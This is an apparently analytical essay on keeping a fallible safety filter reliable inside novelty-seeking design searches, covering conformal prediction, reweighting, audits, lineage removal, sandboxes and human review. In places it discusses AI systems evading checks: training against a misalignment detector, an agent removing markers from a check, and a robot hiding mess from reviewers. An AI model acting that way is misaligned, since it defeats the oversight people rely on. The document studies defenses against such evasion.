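Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. Before running any search, they compared the predictors on a tenth of the molecules, which they had set aside, and found that the predictors already disagreed. For one target, the molecules that the first predictor rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6 out of 1, scored below 0.2 with the predictor trained on different data. Langevin and colleagues used such comparisons to estimate the range of control scores to expect for a given search score, and the control scores during the searches did not fall below that range. They then built two tasks on which the predictors agreed beforehand, and the gap between search and control scores largely disappeared.

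This looks like the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours lucky errors by a predictable amount. That is fairly reassuring, because a designer can measure this amount before starting the search. The original datasets were also small, with 667 to 842 molecules per target and as few as 40 active ones, so better data might remove much of the problem. But Langevin and colleagues also changed the starting molecules for each search in their new tasks, drawing them from the same source as the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a broad random collection. A search that rewards novelty would move away from familiar molecules wherever it started.

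A developer of a safety filter could use the same control by training a second filter on different examples, keeping it out of the search, and occasionally comparing the two filters' verdicts on the archive. A growing gap between the verdicts would be a warning that the first filter may be failing on the candidates the search finds. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the first filter is reliable, because the two may share a blind spot. Examples reserved for the second filter can't improve the first, so when unsafe examples are scarce, halving them might do more harm than the comparison does good.

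### Keeping the search near the training data

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, took a more direct approach to the unreliability of predictors far from their training data. They first fit a generative model to the training inputs, which gives each possible design x a probability p(x) of appearing among them. Let S be the property the designer wants, and P(S | x) the predictor's estimate that x has it. Instead of looking for the x with the highest P(S | x), the method samples designs from

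p(x | S) = P(S | x) · p(x) / P(S)

where P(S) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the predictor gives design A a 50% chance of having the property and design B a 99% chance, but p(x) is 0.01 for A and 0.0001 for B. The products are 0.005 and 0.000099, so the method is about 50 times as likely to propose A. The predictor's enthusiasm for B counts for little because B is so unlike the designs from which the predictor learned.

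Designs with the wanted property are usually so rare that sampling from p(x) would almost never produce one. The method therefore approaches the target in stages:

1. It draws samples from its current search model, q(x), which starts out equal to p(x).
2. It weights each sample by p(x)/q(x) times the predicted chance of meeting an easier target, such as matching the best score from the previous round.
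3. It refits the search model to the weighted samples, raises the target and repeats.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) limits the search. If the search model samples a region 100 times as often as it occurs in the original data, each sample there counts for a hundredth as much.

Brookes and colleagues tested the method by designing fluorescent proteins. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of a real dataset and took the "true" brightness from a separate model fitted to the data. Three methods that ignored p(x) found proteins with high predicted but low true brightness. The new method found brighter proteins than the other seven methods compared.

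The method suits a designer who wants a better version of something known, but it suits a novelty search much less well because the factor p(x) penalises candidates for being unlike the training data. A search that combined this factor with novelty pressure would probably fill the gaps between known examples and seldom go far beyond them. That may be acceptable in some projects, but it makes the search much less open-ended.

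### Retraining on the most relevant examples

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, let the search move and retrain the predictor to follow it. They collect no new labels. At each round t, they give every training example xᵢ the weight

wᵢ = pₜ(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ)

where pₜ is the probability that the search would now propose xᵢ, and p₀ its probability under the original training distribution. They then refit the predictor to maximise the weighted sum of wᵢ · log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where yᵢ is the known label. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Here the predictor may get worse in regions the search has left, in exchange for getting better where the search is now.

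As the search moves away, a few examples get most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how much usable data remains:

nₑ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size nₑ is about 14. A predictor trained with these weights may vary greatly depending on the quirks of the 10 heavily weighted examples. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest skipping the retraining when nₑ is too small, or flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1.

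They tried this on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. The aim was to raise that temperature, and another model again supplied the true values. Retraining gave better designs with all six search methods. The table shows results for three of these methods, using the designs that the predictor rated highest.

| Search method | Median true temperature, fixed predictor | Same, retrained | Prediction error, fixed predictor | Same, retrained |
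|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookes and colleagues' method | 51.5 K | 76.4 K | 17.2 K | 12.9 K |
| The same without p(x) | 57.0 K | 78.9 K | 29.6 K | 24.5 K |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 K | 71.4 K | 7.4 K | 12.7 K |

In the last row, the designs improved while the predictor's error grew, although the errors aren't strictly comparable because the two versions of the search ended up with different materials. A designer can be happy with that outcome, but the developer of a safety filter can't, because the filter is supposed to avoid errors.

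Re-weighting would help a filter whose training set contains a few relevant examples outweighed by the rest. It can't help in a region with no examples, since there is nothing to weight. Many open-ended searches also lack a formula for pₜ. For example, when MAP-Elites uses a language model to rewrite code, researchers would have to estimate from samples how likely the search is to propose a given program.

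### Confidence sets that widen with distance

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to work out which labels it can't rule out for a new case, without changing the predictor. For a safety filter, the result would be "safe", "unsafe" or both, and getting both labels amounts to no verdict.

The basic method needs calibration examples with known labels. Each gets a score for how badly its true label fits the filter's output, for instance one minus the probability the filter gave that label. To judge a new candidate, the method computes the same score for each possible label and keeps the labels whose score is not unusually high among the calibration scores. If the new candidate comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the set C(X) contains the true label Y with a guaranteed probability:

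P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The user chooses α, the tolerated error rate. The guarantee holds for any predictor, although a poor one will often produce sets too large to be useful.

A search breaks the condition about the source because it chooses candidates using a predictor trained on the data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and restore the guarantee by weighting the examples. Each example's weight is again its probability under the search divided by its probability under the training distribution. But the search itself depends on the training data, so they compute each training example's weight for the search that would have resulted if the new candidate had replaced that example in the training set. When data is plentiful, it is simpler to use calibration examples that weren't used to train the predictor,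 because the same ratio then applies to all of them and no swapping is needed.

The weights explain why the sets grow with distance. Suppose α is 10% and there are 99 calibration examples, each with a weight of 1. A new candidate with a weight of 1 has 1% of the total weight, and the method can often rule out a label. A candidate with a weight of 20 has 20/119 of the total, or about 17%. The method can't rule out any label when the candidate's share exceeds α, which in this example happens at any weight above 11.

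Fannjiang and colleagues saw the effect in a search for better virus shells for gene therapy. At every setting, the sets contained the true value close to 90% of the time, as intended. But at the strongest setting, which took the search furthest from the training data, more than 17% of the sets were infinitely wide. An infinitely wide set shows that the method can't bound the value, which is much more useful than a wrong number presented with confidence.

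The guarantee requires that the training examples be independent draws from one distribution and that the relation between a candidate and its label not change. The search must also never propose anything that had no chance of appearing in the training data, a condition that a search for new kinds of program could easily violate. Whoever applies the method must also know the weights. Protein designers often do, because they chose both distributions themselves. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that the confidence set depends on the design algorithm as well as on the model and the data. A team that changed how its search makes new candidates would therefore have to recompute the weights.

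Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over candidates. If 2% of candidates are unsafe, a filter that labels everything safe is right 98% of the time, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every unsafe candidate. Calibrating only on unsafe examples would limit the average miss rate, but all the allowed misses could still fall in one small blind spot. The guarantee also applies to all the candidates the search proposes, so the share of errors can be higher among those that the filter accepts and the archive keeps.

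The filter also has more chances to err in a long search. For 90% confidence of no errors in 100 rounds with one candidate each, the simplest calculation sets α at 0.1% per round, which requires at least 999 calibration examples even for familiar candidates. And once the results of earlier rounds join the training data, the examples are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Fannjiang and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) lists later methods for data that keep changing but does not test them. One, from 2025, detects a shift and then adapts its weights.

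Leong tried conformal re-weighting on four safety classifiers, estimating the weights with a second model trained to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, that model separated the two groups perfectly, which pushed every weight down to the minimum allowed. With all the weights equal, the method silently stopped correcting for the shift. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong measured this for only one kind of shift, a change over time.

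### Rejecting or referring the unfamiliar

When a filter can't judge a candidate reliably, it can abstain by rejecting the candidate or referring it to a person or a slower test. Leong's system abstains whenever the conformal set doesn't contain exactly one label. Abstaining is sensible in a chat service, where most requests resemble earlier ones, but less so in a novelty search, which is built to find unfamiliar candidates.

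The earlier invented example, in which the filter admitted 20 unsafe candidates from an unfamiliar region and 1 from elsewhere, illustrates the downside. Suppose the region also contains 1,900 safe candidates, the filter accepts them all, and the 20 unsafe ones are spread evenly through the region.

| Rule for unfamiliar candidates | Unsafe candidates admitted | Novel safe candidates admitted |
|---|---|---|
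| Trust the filter | 21 | 1,900 |
| Reject the least familiar half | 11 | 950 |
| Reject all of them | 1 | 0 |

Any threshold rejects 95 novel safe candidates for each unsafe one it keeps out. If the misses were concentrated among the least familiar candidates, a loose threshold would reject fewer safe ones for each unsafe one. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe candidate could do. Rejecting so many safe candidates would be absurd for pictures, but perhaps a small loss for programs that could damage a power grid.

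Referring unfamiliar candidates for review keeps the safe ones but takes time. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,920 that the filter accepted would take 160 hours and find 20 unsafe ones. Reviewing a random 200 would take under 17 hours and find about two. Most of the unsafe candidates would remain in the archive, but the sample would reveal that the filter wrongly accepts some unfamiliar candidates, which the original test set could not.

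Review also produces new labels for candidates in the region the search has reached, which re-weighting can't do. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a survey of molecule design, recommends repeated retraining on varied, experimentally verified data, along with cross-checks by independent methods. Retraining on new labels doesn't fix a filter permanently, since the digit classifiers were still easy to fool after fourteen rounds of it. But developers can use each new batch of labels to check how well the filter is currently working.

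### Detectors of the unfamiliar make mistakes too

Abstention depends on detecting that a candidate is unfamiliar. The filter's own confidence is the easiest signal to use, but the evolved images of 2014 showed that it can fail badly. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested a safety classifier by distorting the representations it used, to imitate an update to the underlying language model. At the largest distortion, only 36% of the classifier's high-confidence predictions were right. The inputs themselves had not changed, so the figure doesn't apply directly to new candidates, but a rule that abstained only at low confidence would have missed those errors.

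A separate detector can measure familiarity instead, for example with a generative model like the one behind p(x). Brookes and colleagues note that such models can also misjudge inputs, though they saw no sign of this in their own tests. Another option is to monitor the whole stream of candidates. Leong compared the last 100 or 200 scores from a classifier with its scores on ordinary inputs and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The monitor caught 86.8% of the shifts without raising a false alarm on a matched stream that had no shift. These shifts were easy to detect because most of the new inputs were harmful and the ordinary ones were harmless. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. Candidates in a blind spot get the same scores as safe ones, so a monitor based only on scores could miss them.

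A familiarity detector used inside a search acts as a second filter. If it rejects candidates it classifies as unfamiliar, the only unfamiliar candidates that enter the archive are those it misclassifies as familiar. Getting past two filters is harder than getting past one, but a novelty-seeking search can still find the blind spots they share.

The conflict with novelty is sharpest when the detector and the behaviour descriptor measure the same features, because every gain in novelty then counts as a reason to abstain. They can measure different features instead. For example, a search for programs could reward new solutions to puzzles while the detector checks only which files, tools and network connections a program uses. A program that solved a puzzle in a very new way would still count as familiar if it used the usual files, tools and connections. This works as long as the developers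 know which features matter for safety, but it offers no protection against a danger that involves a feature they left out.

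## Changing the search to put less pressure on the filter

A developer can also leave the filter as it is and change the search, so that the search is less likely to enter blind spots or the filter's misses do less damage. Most of these changes come from projects that had no fallible safety filter, so the evidence for them is largely indirect.

### Remembering rejected candidates

If the search keeps no record of rejected candidates, the areas around them still score as novel. It could instead store each rejected candidate as a marker, which counts in the novelty score but never becomes a parent. A marker lowers the score of everything near it, whether or not it is safe. In the line example, the archive ends at 5, so a safe candidate at 5.9 has a novelty of 0.9. With a marker at 7, the unsafe candidate at 8.5 still scores higher, at 1.5. A second marker at 8 lowers the unsafe candidate's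 score to 0.5, below the safe one's, but a third at 6 lowers the safe candidate's score to 0.1, so the unsafe one scores higher again.

MAP-Elites computes no distances, so it would need another rule, such as closing a cell after five rejections. That rule would also keep out any safe design that belongs in the cell. Behaviour descriptors usually come from running the candidate, so if the filter rejects a candidate before it runs, the search can't place the marker unless it describes candidates by their code.

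Many searches do not retain invalid candidates. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) reports that most earlier work with hard constraints left invalid candidates out of its diversity calculations, though some counted them. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a search that keeps a detailed record of parents and offspring but excludes invalid candidates from it.

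Liapis and colleagues tried keeping invalid game maps. One of their methods ran a second novelty search among the invalid maps, with a separate archive, and moved any valid offspring into the main population. When the search made medium-sized maps mainly by combining two parents, two valid maps differed on average in 48% of their tiles with this method, compared with 30% when the search discarded invalid maps. With mutation alone, both figures were about 57%.

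This method would be a poor model for a safety filter because it never measures distances between valid and invalid maps, so the stored failures don't make nearby valid maps look less novel. It also breeds from the failures. Another of their methods goes further by selecting invalid maps that are close to valid. With a fallible filter, that would evolve candidates already judged unsafe until they passed.

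Searches that use language models can store rejections as advice. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a model summarises which kinds of program the search has recently accepted and rejected, and later prompts include the summary. One example of this advice is "avoid log transforms of sparse columns". Similar advice about a safety filter might steer the model away from dangerous designs, but it would also reveal what the filter looks for. A model told to avoid direct network calls might propose indirect ones. Markers in the novelty score reveal less because the model never reads them.

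### Leaving harmful variation out of the search

Novelty pressure acts only on features in the behaviour descriptor. If the descriptor leaves out network connections, a program gains no novelty by opening a new kind of connection, although it may still open one by accident or because doing so helps it perform. Leaving features out takes almost no computing time, but deciding which ones to omit requires judgement. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the choice of features the most challenging part of novelty search.

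General-purpose features can unintentionally reward harmful variety. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model drops from its working memory. The search's grid has two features, code length and distance from other code in an embedding. Almost any edit can change an embedding, so a harmful edit could put a program in a new cell as easily as a useful one.

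Leaving a feature out of the search also makes changes in it harder to see. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, deliberately damaged a customer-service agent in seven ways and checked whether a generated set of test conversations revealed the damage. The set covered a grid of policy requirements, customer personas and kinds of scenario. One change raised the share of conversations transferred to a human from 36% to 84% on a separate set of hand-written tasks, but no feature of the grid recorded transfers. Yadav suggests adding features based on what the agent does, such as which tools it calls, but did not test this.

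For a safety filter, a sensible compromise is to record such features without rewarding them. The search would ignore network connections when computing novelty, but developers could still sort the archive by them and inspect any unusual groups.

Restricting the search space is a stronger measure. If the search writes programs in a language without network commands, no program can gain novelty or performance by using them, and no filter has to detect them. Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that researchers who evolve robots already do something similar: their simulated worlds contain little besides walls and the objects needed for the task, so a robot often has nothing valuable to damage. Such restrictions also rule out useful discoveries, and Lehman expects that evolved agents will eventually have to work in open environments among people.

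Lehman also suggests adapting methods that make mutations gentler, on the assumption that small changes to a safe parent are more likely to leave it safe. Small steps also make it harder for the search to jump across a band of rejected candidates. Inside a blind spot, however, they would make the offspring of an unsafe parent more likely to stay unsafe and pass the filter.

### A second check that never selects

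MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why it matters how a check is used as well as how accurate it is. The example is a hypothetical list of ideas for training an AI system, 10% of which produce an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. It is also easy to circumvent, because any misaligned system that fails is a small change away from a misaligned system that passes.

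If developers penalise systems for failing the test during training, MacDermott expects about 10% of the systems that pass to be aligned, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If they instead train without the test, discard any system that fails and try another idea at random, the figure is 50%, because out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves.

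An open-ended search falls between these cases. It doesn't adjust candidates directly to satisfy an accept-or-reject filter, but it also doesn't draw each one from scratch. Parents have already passed the filter, and their offspring may inherit whatever let them pass. A second check can stay closer to the 50% case if its results never influence which candidates survive or reproduce. Hiding the check's code is not enough to ensure this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not read the check for invented tool calls, but its scores still helped choose the parents.

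MacDermott concedes that developers rarely pick ideas at random and usually let earlier validation scores guide the next attempt, though he considers this much less harmful than training on the test. He also accepts that the method achieves little when good systems are rare and tests are weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the systems that pass are aligned.

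A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. The odds that a passing system is aligned are

odds(aligned | passes) = [P(passes | aligned) / P(passes | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

Training on a test usually shrinks the fraction in brackets, but it may raise the odds on the right. In MacDermott's example, the fraction is 9 and the odds are 1 to 9, which gives a 50% chance that a system that passes is aligned. If training on the test made every system pass but also made 60% of them aligned, the test would be useless, but that chance would rise to 60%. According to the reply, the attempts also probably aren't independent, because many of the ideas come from the same people and rest on the same assumptions.

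Both arguments support using one check to select candidates and keeping another for audit. The first check raises the share of safe candidates, as the safety scores did in the searches for agent designs, and the second shows what the first missed. The drawback is that the search forgoes the improvement it would have gained by also selecting with the second check.

### How repeated audits leak

Developers will want to act on an audit, but if they change the settings and rerun the search after each bad result, the audit gradually becomes part of the selection. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how large this effect can be with a holdout set, data that an analyst reserves for checking results.

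They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label of +1 or −1, so the numbers could not predict the labels. Half the records were reserved as the holdout. The analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training half, kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout, and used a vote of the 500 strongest to predict the label. The predictions were correct about 50% of the time on new data, but over 63% of the time on the holdout.

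Each confirmation had leaked a little information about the holdout. A number that passed had, on average, a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Adding up 500 of these numbers shifts the total by about 7.6 toward the correct label, against random variation of about 22 (the square root of 500), which is enough to get roughly 63% of the labels right.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, controls what the analyst learns:

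1. The analyst submits a measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program computes it on both halves of the data.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, the analyst gets back only the training result. This reveals no more than that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
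4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the same experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the numbers weakly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The budget matters because the risk of being misled grows with the number of answer sequences the analyst might have seen. A hundred yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, which makes the guarantee worthless. If the program stops after two alarms, only 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 sequences are possible. A check with a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the analyst on any question fixed in advance would then have at most about a 0.5% chance of doing so on the next question, even if the analyst had adapted that question to the earlier answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later method that releases only yes-or-no answers.

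A team auditing a safety filter could follow the same principles by reporting only pass or fail and replacing the audit examples after a few alarms. But the 4-percentage-point threshold that Dwork and colleagues used would hide a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3%. A threshold one-tenth that size needs at least about a hundred times as many examples. The guarantee also assumes that the holdout comes from the distribution of interest, but a novelty search keeps moving away from any fixed set.

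### Auditing accepted candidates at random

Drawing the audit sample from the archive avoids that mismatch. Reviewers examine a random selection of accepted candidates as carefully as they can, including those the filter was sure about. If a share p of the archive is unsafe, the chance of finding no unsafe candidates in a random sample of 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So if reviewers find none in 300, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the archive is unsafe. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 with no unsafe candidates.

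In an archive of 10,000, a share of 1% could mean 100 unsafe candidates. A sample of 300 would miss a blind spot holding 50 of them about 22% of the time. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe candidate. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 2%. It applies only to the archive at the time of sampling, so a search that has since moved into a new region needs a new audit.

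An average can hide a failure confined to one region. When Yadav removed a tool from a retail agent, the agent failed all six of the tasks needing that tool that it had previously passed. Its total still rose from 20 to 21 of 48 because unrelated results happened to improve. Yadav recommends scoring each cell separately, but in a random audit this leaves little evidence per cell. Dividing 300 reviews among 100 cells allows three per cell, and three clean reviews show only that at most 63% of the cell's candidates are unsafe. Developers would do better to take one general sample and a second from the cells the search filled most recently, which are least like the filter's test set.

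### Removing the whole lineage

When an audit finds an unsafe candidate, its relatives are the next ones to check, because a systematic error passes from parent to offspring. In the invented example of growth at 1.2 per generation, one wrongly accepted founder left a lineage of about 32 unsafe candidates. If these sit in an archive of 10,000, a random audit of 300 has a 62% chance of finding at least one. Deleting only the candidates the audit finds would remove about one on average, while deleting the whole lineage whenever the audit finds a member would remove about 20 (62% of 32).

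Reviewers have to decide how far back in a lineage to delete. Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine descends from the same first agent, so deleting from the root would empty the archive. If descendants rarely lose the dangerous feature, reviewers can find where it first appeared by repeatedly checking the middle ancestor and keeping the half that contains the change, which takes about four checks for sixteen generations. Deleting everything descended from that point will still discard some candidates that have become safe by losing the feature.

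Records of parents may also omit programs that influenced a candidate. The search for memory policies shows its language model the parent and several neighbouring programs from the archive. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes a search that adds two examples from outside the parent's line of ancestors to expose the model to other strategies. Through such examples, a trick that fools the filter could spread between candidates that appear unrelated in the records. The search should therefore log every program in each candidate's prompt.

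Deleting the lineage also empties the region it occupied, so the region becomes novel again and the search is rewarded again for returning to it. Developers need to leave markers in place of the deleted candidates, or the search may soon fill the same blind spot again.

Little direct evidence supports this remedy. Ofria's last repair in Avida worked by tracking lineages, but it removed individual organisms that copied themselves faster than their ancestors, and it relied on an exact measure of copying speed.

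### Limiting what a candidate can do

Sandboxes and narrow permissions reduce the harm a candidate can cause if the filter misses it, no matter how unfamiliar the candidate is. This works only when the harm requires something the sandbox blocks, such as network access.

Program searches routinely set basic limits on the programs they run. The search for transmission protocols runs each new program in a sandboxed simulation and stops it after 20 seconds. This mainly limits computing use, and a program that misbehaved only after 20 seconds would look harmless. When a program fails, the search gives the language model up to three chances to repair it. This is reasonable for broken code, but after a safety rejection it would give the model up to three more attempts to get past the filter.

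Lehman lists two further methods from reinforcement learning. In one, a person watches an agent and blocks dangerous actions, and a model learns from these decisions to block such actions itself. In the other, the system asks a person for guidance or hands control to a program known to be safe whenever it meets an unusual situation. Both could prevent harm that a sandbox permits. But the blocking model is another learned filter with blind spots, and the second method depends on the system recognising unusual situations.

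Limits also protect the check itself. GenProg's candidate could not have deleted the target files without write access to them. But the protection ends when a candidate leaves the sandbox. The products of a search can reach people who never ran it, as with Sakana's dataset of "verified" kernels, so a candidate needs another review before it gets wider permissions.

### Putting people at admission

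A person who approves each candidate before it enters the archive can stop any that the filter wrongly accepted from becoming parents. Lehman thinks some human involvement may be unavoidable in safe exploration. A search can learn what is unsafe from an accurate model of the world, labelled examples of every danger, or an overseer who intervenes. Each requires extensive knowledge of the domain or direct human attention.

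In one run of the search for memory policies, about 12% of 1,500 proposals, or roughly 180, entered the archive. At 20 minutes each, reviewing those 180 would take 60 hours, compared with 500 hours for all the proposals. At the same admission rate, a run of 100,000 proposals would need 4,000 hours of review, about two years of full-time work for one person.

Researchers have long faced this problem in interactive evolution, where people choose the parents. According to Lehman, the work becomes monotonous and exhausting, so researchers have shared it among many people or trained a model to predict their choices. Sharing the work leaves the choices to people, but a model that predicts them would again be a learned filter inside the search.

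When people decide which candidates a search admits, those that look safe to a hurried or tired reviewer have an advantage. Lehman illustrates this incentive with a cleaning robot that earns approval from people who only glance at the room, and so may learn to hide the mess under a rug. Even a reviewer who spent 20 minutes could easily have approved agent 114's removal of the markers.

MAP-Elites allows a compromise that requires less human review. Its novelty pressure comes from empty cells, so a person could review only the first candidate to enter each one. With 100 cells, this would take at most about 33 hours, however long the search ran, unless reviewers rejected many of the first candidates. Later candidates would have to outperform an approved occupant, so useless but dangerous ones could no longer get in just because a cell was empty. Unsafe candidates that perform well could still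 replace the occupant, so this measure mainly reduces the risk that novelty-seeking adds.

### Ranking the remedies

The table orders the remedies by how early they interrupt the argument. The last two interrupt no step.

| Remedy | Step it weakens | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the search space | Leaving the filter's tested range | Covers only harms that designers can specify |
| Leave harmful features out of the descriptor | Leaving the tested range, and later filling the blind spot | Performance can still lead there |
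| Store rejected candidates | Rejected regions staying novel | Penalises nearby safe candidates too |
| Have people approve admissions | A mistake becoming a parent | Takes many hours, and people make mistakes |
| Remove unsafe lineages | A mistake's offspring spreading | Someone must first find one unsafe member |
| Audit at random or with a separate check | None, but reveals failures | Misses small or new blind spots |
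| Limit permissions | None, but reduces the harm | Ends when a candidate leaves the sandbox |

Remedies that act earlier are not necessarily stronger. Storing rejections acts third, but on the line example it did not make the safe candidate reliably more attractive than the unsafe one. Limits on permissions act last, but they deserve priority in practice because they still help when the filter and every other remedy have failed. Random audits and lineage removal work best together, since an audit finds only a few unsafe candidates and developers can use the family records to find the rest. Developers have to start those records before the first run, because they may not be able to reconstruct later which programs the language model saw when it wrote a candidate.
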